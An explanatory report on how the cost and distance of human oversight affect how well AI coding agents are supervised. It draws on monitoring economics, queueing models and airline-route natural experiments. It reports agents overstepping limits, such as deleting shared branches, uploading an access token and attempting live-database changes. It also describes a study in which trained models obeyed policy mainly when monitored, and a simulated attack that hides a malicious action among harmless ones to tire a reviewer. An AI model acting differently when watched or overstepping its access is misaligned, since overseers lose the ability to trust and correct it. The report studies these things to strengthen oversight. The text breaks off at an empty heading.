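# Does the cost and closeness of human oversight change how well AI agents are supervised?

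## How people supervise AI agents, and what makes it costly or distant

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with limited direction. The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for, who bears the harm if the work goes wrong. The overseer is the person who checks the work. A programmer who uses an agent on a hobby project is both. In a company, the employer is the principal, and the overseer is whichever employee reads what the agent has done.

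Overseeing an agent takes time and interrupts other work, and people often do it late or from a distance. The question is whether these conditions change how many of an agent's mistakes people catch. Coding agents, which write and run software, are a convenient place to start because software teams had routines for checking one another's work before agents arrived.

### A coding agent's working day

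Suppose a developer asks an agent to rewrite the login code for an online shop. At ten in the morning, the agent needs to run commands to see how the old code behaves. Before each one, its software shows the developer a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse a single action. By noon the agent has written a plan, which the developer sends back once and then approves. At six the developer goes home and the agent carries on alone. By the next morning, the agent has opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the team's shared code. A colleague reads it after lunch and merges it, which makes the changes part of the product. Three weeks later, the security team reviews the logs.

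The example is invented, but each part of it has a real counterpart. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 let people approve individual actions as they come up. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a coding agent that ran for 25 hours. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight that return finished pull requests by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

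What happens after six o'clock depends on the agent's settings, and prompting a person before each action is one of several options. Under auto-approval, actions go ahead without asking anyone. Under an automated check, a model decides in a person's place whether to allow each action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, now starts most interactive sessions with an automated check, so on default settings most of the ten o'clock prompts would never reach the developer.

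### What the overseer sees and can still undo

The day offers four points at which a person can check the agent: each action, the plan, the finished output and a later audit.

A permission prompt appears before the agent acts, so a developer who refuses has nothing to undo. However, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Whether the developer can undo an approved action depends on how the agent carried it out. Anthropic lets Claude Code users rewind edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes that a shell command made to the same files or, in most cases, edits by subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task.

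Reviewing a plan also lets people catch mistakes before they cause damage, but in less detail. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. The developer can approve the plan, ask for changes or rewrite it. Correcting a misunderstanding takes little effort at this stage, but the plan leaves out most of the commands the agent will run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. A plan in those words would have looked harmless, but the agent matched a pattern against the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

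A person reviewing a finished pull request sees a diff, a line-by-line display of what changed in the code. The team can discard the changes until someone merges them. But a diff shows only changes to files, so a reviewer could read every line and still miss other things the agent did. For example, Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another that attempted to alter the structure of a live database.

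An audit can cover the whole session, since the auditor has the full record and may know what resulted. But by then, much of the harm may be irreversible. In May and June 2026, Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged and graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. A zero meant a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database rated a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rated a 10. (A model did the grading, but a human auditor would face the same range.) An auditor can usually undo harm near the bottom of that scale, but finding harm near the top mostly helps prevent future cases. Even harm that is easy to undo can become harder to reverse with time. By default, Claude Code deletes the snapshots it needs for rewinding about 30 days after a session last saved one, and after that the team depends on its own version history.

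### Latency, friction, attention and closeness

People who complain that oversight is "expensive" can mean several things, and four of them need separate names.

Review latency is the time between an agent's action or request and a person's response to it. Studies of pull requests measure it differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts the hours from a pull request's creation to its closure. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) separates that span from first response time, the wait until a reviewer's first comment. First response time is closer to the definition used here, because time to closure also includes the back-and-forth over revisions. A pull request can take a long time to close because reviewers neglected it or because they reviewed it thoroughly.

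Friction is the effort each check takes, such as reading, clicking or switching tasks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to "refactor the authentication module", which can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command or call to another program. Each prompt interrupts the developer's other work. An opaque prompt adds another kind of friction, because the developer has to read the script to know what "python3 setup.py" will do.

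An overseer's attention budget is the total time and concentration available for checking in a given period. Two hundred prompts at fifteen seconds each use up fifty minutes of it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats allocating attention as central to overseeing agents, whereas conventional software relies on a person issuing commands. Having AI do some of the reading is an obvious way to save attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for code review had less difficulty with review volume, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. The data are correlational, and the interviews suggest that heavy volume drives people to adopt AI review, so the tools may help more than the comparison indicates.

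Closeness is how near the overseer is to the work in place, in time and in knowledge of it. Closeness in time overlaps with review latency, but closeness in place and in knowledge do not. For example, a reviewer can answer within a minute without knowing anything about the code.

Friction, latency and closeness can easily vary separately. The ten o'clock prompt reaches the developer who set the task just as the agent is about to act, so latency is close to zero and closeness is high, but by the fortieth prompt the friction is considerable. The pull request takes one click to open, but then waits half a day for a colleague who has never worked on the log-in code. Replacing forty prompts with a single review at the end of the day would reduce friction but increase latency, so a study comparing the two arrangements could not separate the effects of these changes.

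Closer oversight is not clearly better, because the person who wrote the instructions knows the task best but is also likely to overlook whatever the instructions left out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that people involved in agents' pull requests often just steer the agent, without independently reviewing the code.

### Measuring the quality of oversight

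Three measures describe how well an overseer performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or faulty outputs that the overseer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or sound outputs that the overseer stops. Time to correction is the time from when a mistake happens until someone fixes it, and it matters most for mistakes that get past earlier checks.

Catch rate and false alarm rate usually have to be read together, since an overseer who blocks every action will catch all the bad ones. In Anthropic's early tests of its automated check, a fast first filter stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Adding a second stage to recheck flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a catch rate of 83%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real oversteps.

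Time to correction is harder to measure. Researchers can count reverts, in which a team undoes an earlier change, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that a revert may reflect a redesign or routine maintenance rather than a defect.

The figure that companies most readily have is the approval rate, the share of all requests that people approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. By itself that number does not measure the quality of oversight. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

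approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

and many combinations of the three give the same result. The table shows four imaginary overseers who each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 30.

| Overseer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Careful but jumpy | 2 | 2 | 28 | 97% | 100% | 2.8% |
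| Misses most harm | 150 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate is almost useless for judging how well an overseer catches them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of plans. That comparison is suggestive at best, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing "keep planning", which a developer may do over a matter of taste even when the plan is harmless. Settling the question requires knowing which requests were harmful. One way to do this is for a researcher to safely plant known bad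 requests among the real ones.

### Whether to look, and how hard

The cost of oversight can affect whether an overseer looks at a piece of work and, if so, how carefully. The overall catch rate is the share of faults in the work people examine multiplied by the share of those faults they catch. For example, if people examine 60% of the faulty changes and catch half of the faults in those, they catch 30% of the total. Formal models of monitoring treat the two decisions differently, and improving each takes different remedies. A clearer display helps reviewers with the changes they read, but not with the changes they never open.

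*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who knowingly give up checking an agent's actions by turning on auto-approval, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. It is harder to tell whether people review finished code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in its sample were merged within six minutes of creation. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is little time to read a substantial change, so many of the fast merges probably had no review after submission, though some developers may have read the code during the session, before the pull request existed. The slower group is not clear evidence of human review either, because its reviews and comments include those by bots.

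Human review can become more or less thorough when AI writes the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. It also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. People can review fewer pull requests while examining the ones they do review more closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found signs of less thorough review at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read code carefully before approving it without comment, so this increase alone does not establish that they let more faults through.

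### Volume and the law

At that company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by routing work around human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, raises the same worry about agents in general. It says that people have fewer opportunities to step in when an agent fails than with other AI systems, and that where many agents interact, oversight can be overwhelmed before anyone intervenes.

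Legislators have begun to require human oversight. The best-known provision is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or maximum review latency. It comes closest to prescribing an amount of checking for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match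 before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Delays in writing the technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use, so an agent that did the same work would probably come under Article 14. The page does not list ordinary coding agents as high-risk.

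## What models of costly monitoring predict

The law mostly lets overseers and their employers decide how long to spend reviewing an agent's work. Researchers have modelled similar decisions by arms inspectors, investors and managers for decades. Even a much simpler model, with one overseer and one permission prompt, shows how the cost of reviewing can change the share of problems the overseer catches.

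### How long to look at one action

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is harmful with probability *b* and would then cost *L* dollars. The overseer can study the action for *e* seconds, and each second costs *c* dollars. (Here *c* is a cost, not the catch rate.) Longer study catches more harm, but with diminishing returns: the catch rate is 1 − exp(−*ke*), where *k* reflects how quickly the overseer can work out what an action would do. The total expected cost is

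*bL* exp(−*ke*) + *ce*

The first term is the expected loss from harm that gets past the overseer, and the second is the cost of the overseer's time. Another second is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. At the point where the two are equal,

*e* = ln(*bLk*/*c*)/*k*

and the catch rate is 1 − *c*/(*bLk*). If *bLk* is at most *c*, even the first second costs more than it saves, and the best choice is to approve without looking.

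For example, suppose *k* is 0.05, so the overseer recognises half of all harmful actions within about 14 seconds. Suppose also that the overseer's time costs two cents a second, or $72 an hour, and that a harmful action costs $1,000.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Cost per second | Time spent | Catch rate | Expected loss from missed harm, per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.02 | 64 seconds | 96% | $0.40 |
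| 1% | $0.04 | 51 seconds | 92% | $0.80 |
| 0.1% | $0.02 | 18 seconds | 60% | $0.40 |
| 0.1% | $0.04 | 4 seconds | 20% | $0.80 |

Doubling the cost of time spent checking barely changes the catch rate when one action in a hundred is harmful, but cuts it by two-thirds when one in a thousand is. The cost of checking therefore affects the catch rate more when harmful actions are rarer. But doubling the cost does the same dollar damage in both cases, because the larger drop in the catch rate applies to fewer harmful actions.

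The losses in the table also do not fall when the agent becomes ten times safer, because the overseer responds by checking less and just as much harm gets through. The only benefit is saved time. This exact offset depends on the exponential curve, and it ends once the overseer stops checking, which happens here when fewer than one action in 2,500 is harmful. But with any curve that has diminishing returns, people still check less as agents improve.

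Friction often includes a fixed amount of time lost before any reading, such as in switching away from other work. If time is worth two cents a second and one action in a thousand is harmful, checking for the best length of time saves the overseer only 23 cents on average compared with blind approval. An interruption that loses more than 12 seconds of work outweighs that saving. If one action in a hundred is harmful, checking is still worthwhile with an interruption of nearly seven minutes. A small fixed loss of time can therefore stop people from looking at a reliable agent's work at all, without affecting how carefully they read an unreliable one's.

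A reviewer who knows the code less well has a lower *k*. Halving *k* reduces the catch rate exactly as much as doubling *c*, but it can either increase or decrease reading time. When one action in a hundred is harmful, the less knowledgeable reviewer reads for 101 seconds instead of 64 and still catches a smaller share of the harmful actions. When one in a thousand is harmful, the same reviewer stops after 9 seconds instead of 18. Reading time is therefore a poor guide to the quality of oversight unless the reviewers know the work equally well.

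The calculations so far assume that the overseer bears the whole loss. An employee who would feel only a tenth of it, through a reprimand or a lost bonus, treats a $1,000 loss as $100. If one action in a hundred is harmful, that employee would spend 18 seconds checking each action instead of 64, and would catch 60% of the harmful ones instead of 96%. The principal could reward good checking, but would first need a way to measure it.

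### When the other side expects a check

In the effort model, the share of harmful actions does not depend on what the overseer does. Models of human monitoring usually drop that assumption, because people may behave better when they expect to be checked.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who finances a firm when only the firm knows how much it earned, unless someone pays for an audit. Without audits, the payment to the investor cannot depend on earnings, because the firm would always report whichever figure let it pay least. When the contract fixes in advance which reports will trigger an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount without an audit unless its earnings fall below some threshold, in which case it defaults, is audited and pays less. In one of Townsend's examples,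 free audits would cover every outcome, and as they become more expensive they cover only the worst outcomes and eventually none.

Auditing only a random share of low reports can work even better. Suppose a firm owes $100 and has earned $150. If it pays in full, it keeps $50. If it reports earning only $50 and hands that over, it keeps $100, unless an audit exposes the lie and it loses everything. Auditing slightly more than half of all low reports is enough to make lying less profitable, on average, than paying in full. Townsend points out that the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest while the investor spends less on audits.

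It would be a mistake to check an AI agent's work only when it reports a problem, the way an investor audits a firm under a debt contract. A firm that reports a good year has to pay in full, so the investor can skip the audit. An agent that reports success loses nothing if the report is wrong, so an overseer who examined only the reported failures would miss every fault that the agent had overlooked or left out.

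In an inspection game, each side has to anticipate the other because no contract settles when checks will happen. Some early work concerned arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modelled an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In the standard workplace version, a worker decides whether to work or shirk at the same time as the employer decides whether to inspect. A worker caught shirking loses the wage.

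Suppose the wage is $100, working costs the worker $40 in effort, and an inspection costs $10. If the employer always inspected, the worker would always work and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the employer never inspected, the worker would always shirk. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable:

- The employer inspects 40% of the time. Shirking saves the worker $40 of effort but carries a 40% chance of losing $100, so the worker has no reason to prefer either choice.
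- The worker shirks 10% of the time. A $10 inspection then has a 10% chance of saving the employer $100, so the employer has no reason to prefer either choice.

If the cost of an inspection doubles to $20, the worker shirks more often, 20% of the time, but the employer still inspects 40% of the time. Someone who counted only inspections would therefore miss the increase in bad work. The result seems odd because each side's behavior depends on the other side's costs. It assumes that both sides know those costs and react to them precisely, which real employers and workers may not do.

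The employer can do better by promising an inspection rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. In the example, an employer who credibly promised to inspect slightly more than 40% of the time would make working the better choice every time. The promise is hard to keep because, once everyone is working, each inspection looks like a waste of $10. An organisation that audits a fixed share of its agents' sessions faces the same temptation to cut back after a few months in which audits find no problems.

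### Approving without knowing

An overseer with the right to refuse can still have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate looks for a project to propose and a manager can overrule the proposal. The manager can also study the options, learning what each is worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* takes more effort. An informed manager picks the project that is best for the firm. An uninformed manager leaves real authority with the subordinate, approving whatever is proposed because the proposal is on average better than nothing and a project picked blindly could be much worse.

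Let *B* be the value of the manager's preferred project, let *e* now be the probability that the subordinate finds something to propose, and let *α* be the fraction of *B* that the subordinate's favourite delivers on average. Before subtracting the cost of studying the options, the manager expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

so becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B*. If the subordinate finds a project 95% of the time and it delivers half of *B*, that comes to 52% of *B*. If it delivers 90% of *B*, the figure drops to about 15%. Managers study less when they have capable subordinates who want roughly what they want, much as the overseer in the effort model relaxes when harm is rare.

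Overload has the same effect for a different reason. A manager with many subordinates must divide limited attention among them, and each extra subordinate makes it more costly to attend to the others. If the cost of additional attention rises in proportion to the total in use, doubling the number of subordinates halves the chance that the manager is informed about any one proposal. When a project is urgent because it will soon be obsolete, the manager also investigates for less time before giving up and approving it.

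In Aghion and Tirole's model, limited oversight also has a benefit. Subordinates put less effort into finding projects when they expect the manager to overrule them, so a busy manager gets more initiative from them. As a result, firms in the model do best when they are somewhat overloaded. A coding agent has no obvious reason to work less hard when its user may reject the plan, so this benefit probably does not carry over to AI agents.

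Their reasoning about blind approval assumes that an unexamined proposal is worth more on average than doing nothing. A command with even a small chance of deleting a company's customer records may not satisfy that assumption, and an overseer who cannot tell what such a command does should refuse it.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this framework to ask whether a person or an AI should have the final say. In their model, the AI finds the organisation's best option with a known probability and without effort, and otherwise recommends nothing. A person can also find a good option, but only with effort. If the AI has the final say, the person's effort makes a difference only when the AI recommends nothing, so a more reliable AI gives the person less reason to try. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as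 people "fall[ing] asleep at the wheel".

In a worked example by Athey and colleagues, the person's chance of finding an option equals the AI's chance of failing. Suppose the person's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. Working alone, the person always finds their favourite, and the organisation gets 80% of the possible value. If the organisation adds an AI that succeeds half the time and gives it the final say, the organisation gets only 70%. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the organisation gains from using it. They conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose recommendations its staff dislike, to keep people working.

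In the effort model, a better agent can never make the overseer worse off, because the same person does the checking and bears the loss. In the model of Athey and colleagues, the person makes the effort but the organisation gets much of the benefit. Their model may still be optimistic, because its basic AI makes no recommendation when it does not know the answer. An AI agent can carry on with a mistaken plan without any sign of trouble, and an overseer who has stopped watching would not know when to step in.

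### Queues and tired reviewers

None of these models includes a backlog. Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, so that a review takes three minutes on average. Requests arrive at random, and the reviewer takes them in order. In the standard queueing model, where review times also vary at random, the average time from request to answer is one hour divided by the reviewer's spare capacity:

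average time to an answer = 60 minutes / (20 − requests per hour)

At 10 requests an hour, a request takes 6 minutes on average. At 18 it takes 30 minutes, and at 19 it takes a full hour, of which 57 minutes is waiting. The reviewer still has a few idle minutes an hour at 19 requests, but requests come in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch. At 20 an hour, the backlog grows without limit. A team with plenty of slack can therefore easily absorb a doubling of requests per reviewer, like the one at the company that ordered its developers to double their output, but a team that was already half busy can't keep up.

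Reviewers can shorten the wait by reading faster. At 18 requests an hour, cutting the average review from three minutes to two and a half reduces the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to 10. In the effort model, a backlog raises *c* because every second spent on one request also delays the requests behind it. High volume can therefore lower the catch rate even if no reviewer is tired. Evidence on workload is needed to determine whether reviewers actually respond this way.

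Reviewer fatigue adds a further problem. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an automated guard that lets some of an agent's actions through and sends the rest to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 proposed actions that a language model and a set of fixed rules had scored for risk.

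| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking the person about everything lets more danger through than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25 reviews and 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack worked 40% of the time when the guard sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent only about a quarter of them.

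The simulation involved no people, and Turan is clear that the pattern follows from an assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of it. Even under that assumption, holding some actions back helps only because the guard has some ability to tell which are safe. The exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, so a guard that chose actions at random would do best to send all of them. The test set is also unusual, because about two-thirds of its actions called for approval or blocking and many were deliberately hard to judge. In ordinary use most prompts are harmless, which could make it easier to hold back the right ones but would also leave the reviewer searching for much rarer dangers. The simulation is a good reason to measure how reviewers tire, but a company can't use it to decide what share of actions to escalate.

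### How using agents could weaken the overseer

Turan's reviewer tires over a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents also weakens, more slowly, the abilities that oversight requires. Someone who lets an agent write the code gets less practice at writing it and loses track of how the product works. Both make it harder to recognise the agent's mistakes. In the effort model, this would appear as a gradual fall in *k*. Because the overseer's own use of agents causes that fall, today's catch rate would overstate next year's.

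Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in factories and other plants where people monitor automatic controls. Operators who rarely take control lose their skill, but when they have to step in, something has usually gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. They also need time to learn the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Later laboratory work on rare targets also examines this difficulty. Making operators keep a log did not solve it, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

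Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Many developers who now review agents' code learned to program without agents, so a similar decline in skill could take years to show up.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make poor oversight worse, a mechanism absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful checking harder still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

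Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and the person must follow its plan while it is under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The supporting evidence is mostly indirect: studies of critical thinking among AI users, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. A more direct test would follow the same overseers for months and measure how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to monitor overseers.

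Another of their proposals is to add some friction on purpose, for example by having users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The effort model predicts that making checking harder reduces it, but the proposal is compatible with the model if the added step makes the overseer think about the action, which raises *k*. An extra click only raises *c*. A designer would have to test whether a given step raises *k* or only *c*, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the steps that work.

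### Deterrence, detection and advice

Monitoring can improve work by deterring bad work, by detecting it in time to stop or repair it, and by letting the overseer give advice. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants above all to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as reliably and quickly as possible. Deterrence explains the random audits in Townsend's model and the worker's choices in the inspection game. The effort model, the queue and Turan's simulation are about detection. Aghion and Tirole's informed manager, who replaces a mediocre project with a better one, comes closest to giving advice.

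Detection carries over to AI agents most directly, because refusing a command that would delete a database saves the database whatever the agent's reasons for issuing the command. Advice also carries over, as when a developer corrects an agent's plan. But a human colleague may remember the correction for years, while an agent may need it again in its next session unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions or uses it in training.

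Deterrence is harder to apply to AI agents, because they have no wage to lose. It could still work if agents act differently when they think someone is watching. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested this with versions of Kimi K2.6, a language model with publicly available weights. In one task, company policy told the AI to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one, and a file in its working environment indicated whether the session was monitored. A comparison version, given only brief training in tool use and the consequences of oversight, followed the policy in 47% of monitored sessions and 12% of unmonitored ones. In two other tasks, monitoring made little or no difference to the comparison version's behavior.

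The researchers also built a version that valued helping as many users as possible and treated rules as a means to that end. At first, its compliance was 1 to 18 percentage points higher under monitoring, depending on the task. After further training that rewarded following company policy, the gap grew to between 43 and 95 points. Every session in this training was monitored, so obeying only when watched earned the same reward as always obeying. The comparison version developed no such gap in two of the three tasks after the same training. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but because the researchers chose the traits that produced it, the results don't indicate how common it is among deployed agents. Obeying the policy also meant serving customers worse, so monitoring increased compliance without improving service.

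Even if visible monitoring deters an AI agent, it may only move the bad behavior to sessions the agent believes nobody will check. Random audits avoid this if the agent cannot tell in advance which sessions they will cover.

Studies of human workers can mix all three channels. If closer monitoring reduces workers' mistakes mainly because they fear punishment, it could reduce AI agents' mistakes much less. A reduction that comes from overseers spotting more faults or giving better advice is more likely to carry over to AI agents.

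## Natural experiments on distance between overseers and the people they oversee

Comparing nearby overseers with distant ones is a poor test of whether distance weakens oversight, because people choose how far apart to be. A company may build its most important factory close to headquarters so that managers can watch it. Tesla, for example, said it wanted to build its electric roadster factory "as close to our headquarters as possible" to keep better control over production. If nearby factories do better, that could be because managers watch them more closely or because they were more promising from the start.

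A natural experiment can separate these explanations. It is a change that researchers did not arrange and that affected some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Economists have used new flights, office closures and a botched relocation to study what happens when overseers become nearer, farther away or scarcer. The overseers were managers, investors, bank supervisors and software engineers, and none of them was checking an AI agent. Most of the studies measured results without observing the oversight, so it is hard to tell whether the results came from deterrence, detection or advice.

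### New flights to old factories

*Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2013) studies American manufacturers between 1977 and 2005. When an airline opens a faster route between a company's headquarters and one of its factories, managers can visit more easily even though neither building has moved. In 1985, for example, the fastest flight from Boston to Memphis stopped in Atlanta. In October 1986, Northwest Airlines began flying direct because it had opened a hub in Memphis. Managers at a Boston company could then reach a Memphis factory much faster.

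Investment at the factory might have risen in 1986 anyway, perhaps because interest rates fell. Suppose it rose from 10% to 12% of the value of the factory's buildings and equipment, while investment at factories without a faster route rose from 10% to 11%. The estimated effect of the flight is the extra one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the flight. Giroud compared factories that gained a faster route with all those that had not yet gained one, including many that never would.

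Airlines may add flights to places that are already growing, so a boom in Memphis could have led both Northwest and the Boston company to expand there. Giroud therefore adjusted for investment at other factories in the same area, such as a Memphis factory run from Chicago, whose managers' journey had not changed. He also adjusted for investment at the same company's other factories, in case the whole company was expanding.

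These adjustments cannot account for something that affects a single factory. For example, a company with big plans for its Memphis site might lobby an airline for a better connection. But an airline is unlikely to open a hub or merge with a competitor for the sake of one factory. Hub openings and mergers accounted for 22% of the 10,533 cases in which a factory gained a faster route, and the effects in those cases were at least as large as in the rest. The effects also remained when the factory's own airport gained no new flight. The direct service from Boston to Memphis, for instance, shortened the journey to a factory in Little Rock, although the last leg from Memphis did not change.

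On average, a faster route raised a factory's investment by 8% to 9% ($213,000 to $239,000 in 1997 dollars). It raised productivity (output from given amounts of labour, materials and capital) by 1.3% to 1.4%. Neither measure changed before the route opened. Investment began to rise six to twelve months afterwards, and productivity about six months after that. Saving less than two hours on a round trip made no clear difference, while saving more than four hours raised investment by 15%.

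The effect was about twice as strong at companies with few headquarters staff per factory. The effort model predicts this if a manager's time is worth more when fewer managers share the work. The effect was also weaker after 1995, when managers could replace some visits with email and video calls.

Giroud's data cover flights and factory accounts, but not whether managers visited the factories more often. A visit could frighten a lazy factory manager, reveal a fault or bring useful advice, and Giroud could not separate these effects. Higher investment also doesn't show that factories made fewer mistakes. The productivity gain is better evidence of improvement, although new equipment bought with the investment could explain some of it. The gain does at least suggest that closer attention did not, on balance, reduce local managers' initiative, which is a risk in Aghion and Tirole's model.

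### Investors and the companies they already fund

Venture capitalists invest in young companies and often help run them. These companies may succeed because of that help or because the investors chose well. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, separated these explanations by looking at new airline routes that opened after an investor had already chosen a company. In one of their examples, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was funding a drug company in Salt Lake City when Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston in 1988.

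They found 1,131 pairs of investors and companies that gained a faster route, saving an average of 126 minutes on a round trip. Afterwards, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent drew 5.8% more citations from later ones. A company's chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1.0 percentage point, and the chance of either a public offering or a sizeable acquisition rose by 1.4 points. Most of the improvement came one to two years after the route opened. As in the factory study, hub openings and airline mergers gave similar results.

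Bernstein and colleagues could not observe how much time investors spent with each company, so they surveyed 306 investors. About 83% agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often. However, the flight was hypothetical, and only one in seven of the people invited took part. More persuasive evidence comes from companies with several investors, where one usually takes the lead and does most of the monitoring. Faster routes to the lead investor improved results, but faster routes to the other investors had almost no effect. If the flights had helped by bringing in customers or skilled workers, it should not have mattered which investor they connected to the company.

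Investors' advice is the most likely explanation for the effect on patents. Patents come from new work, whereas detecting problems would mainly prevent losses, and most investors in the survey said that direct flights help them advise companies effectively. The effect was also about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies, which probably need the most help. However, the study can't rule out that founders also work harder when they expect frequent visits.

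Before the flights improved, the investors seem to have been responding sensibly to the cost of travel, like the overseer in the effort model, rather than neglecting distant companies through carelessness. A rough calculation by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that the gains from being as involved as they were after the flights improved would not have covered the cost of steps such as hiring more partners.

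### Familiarity without better judgement

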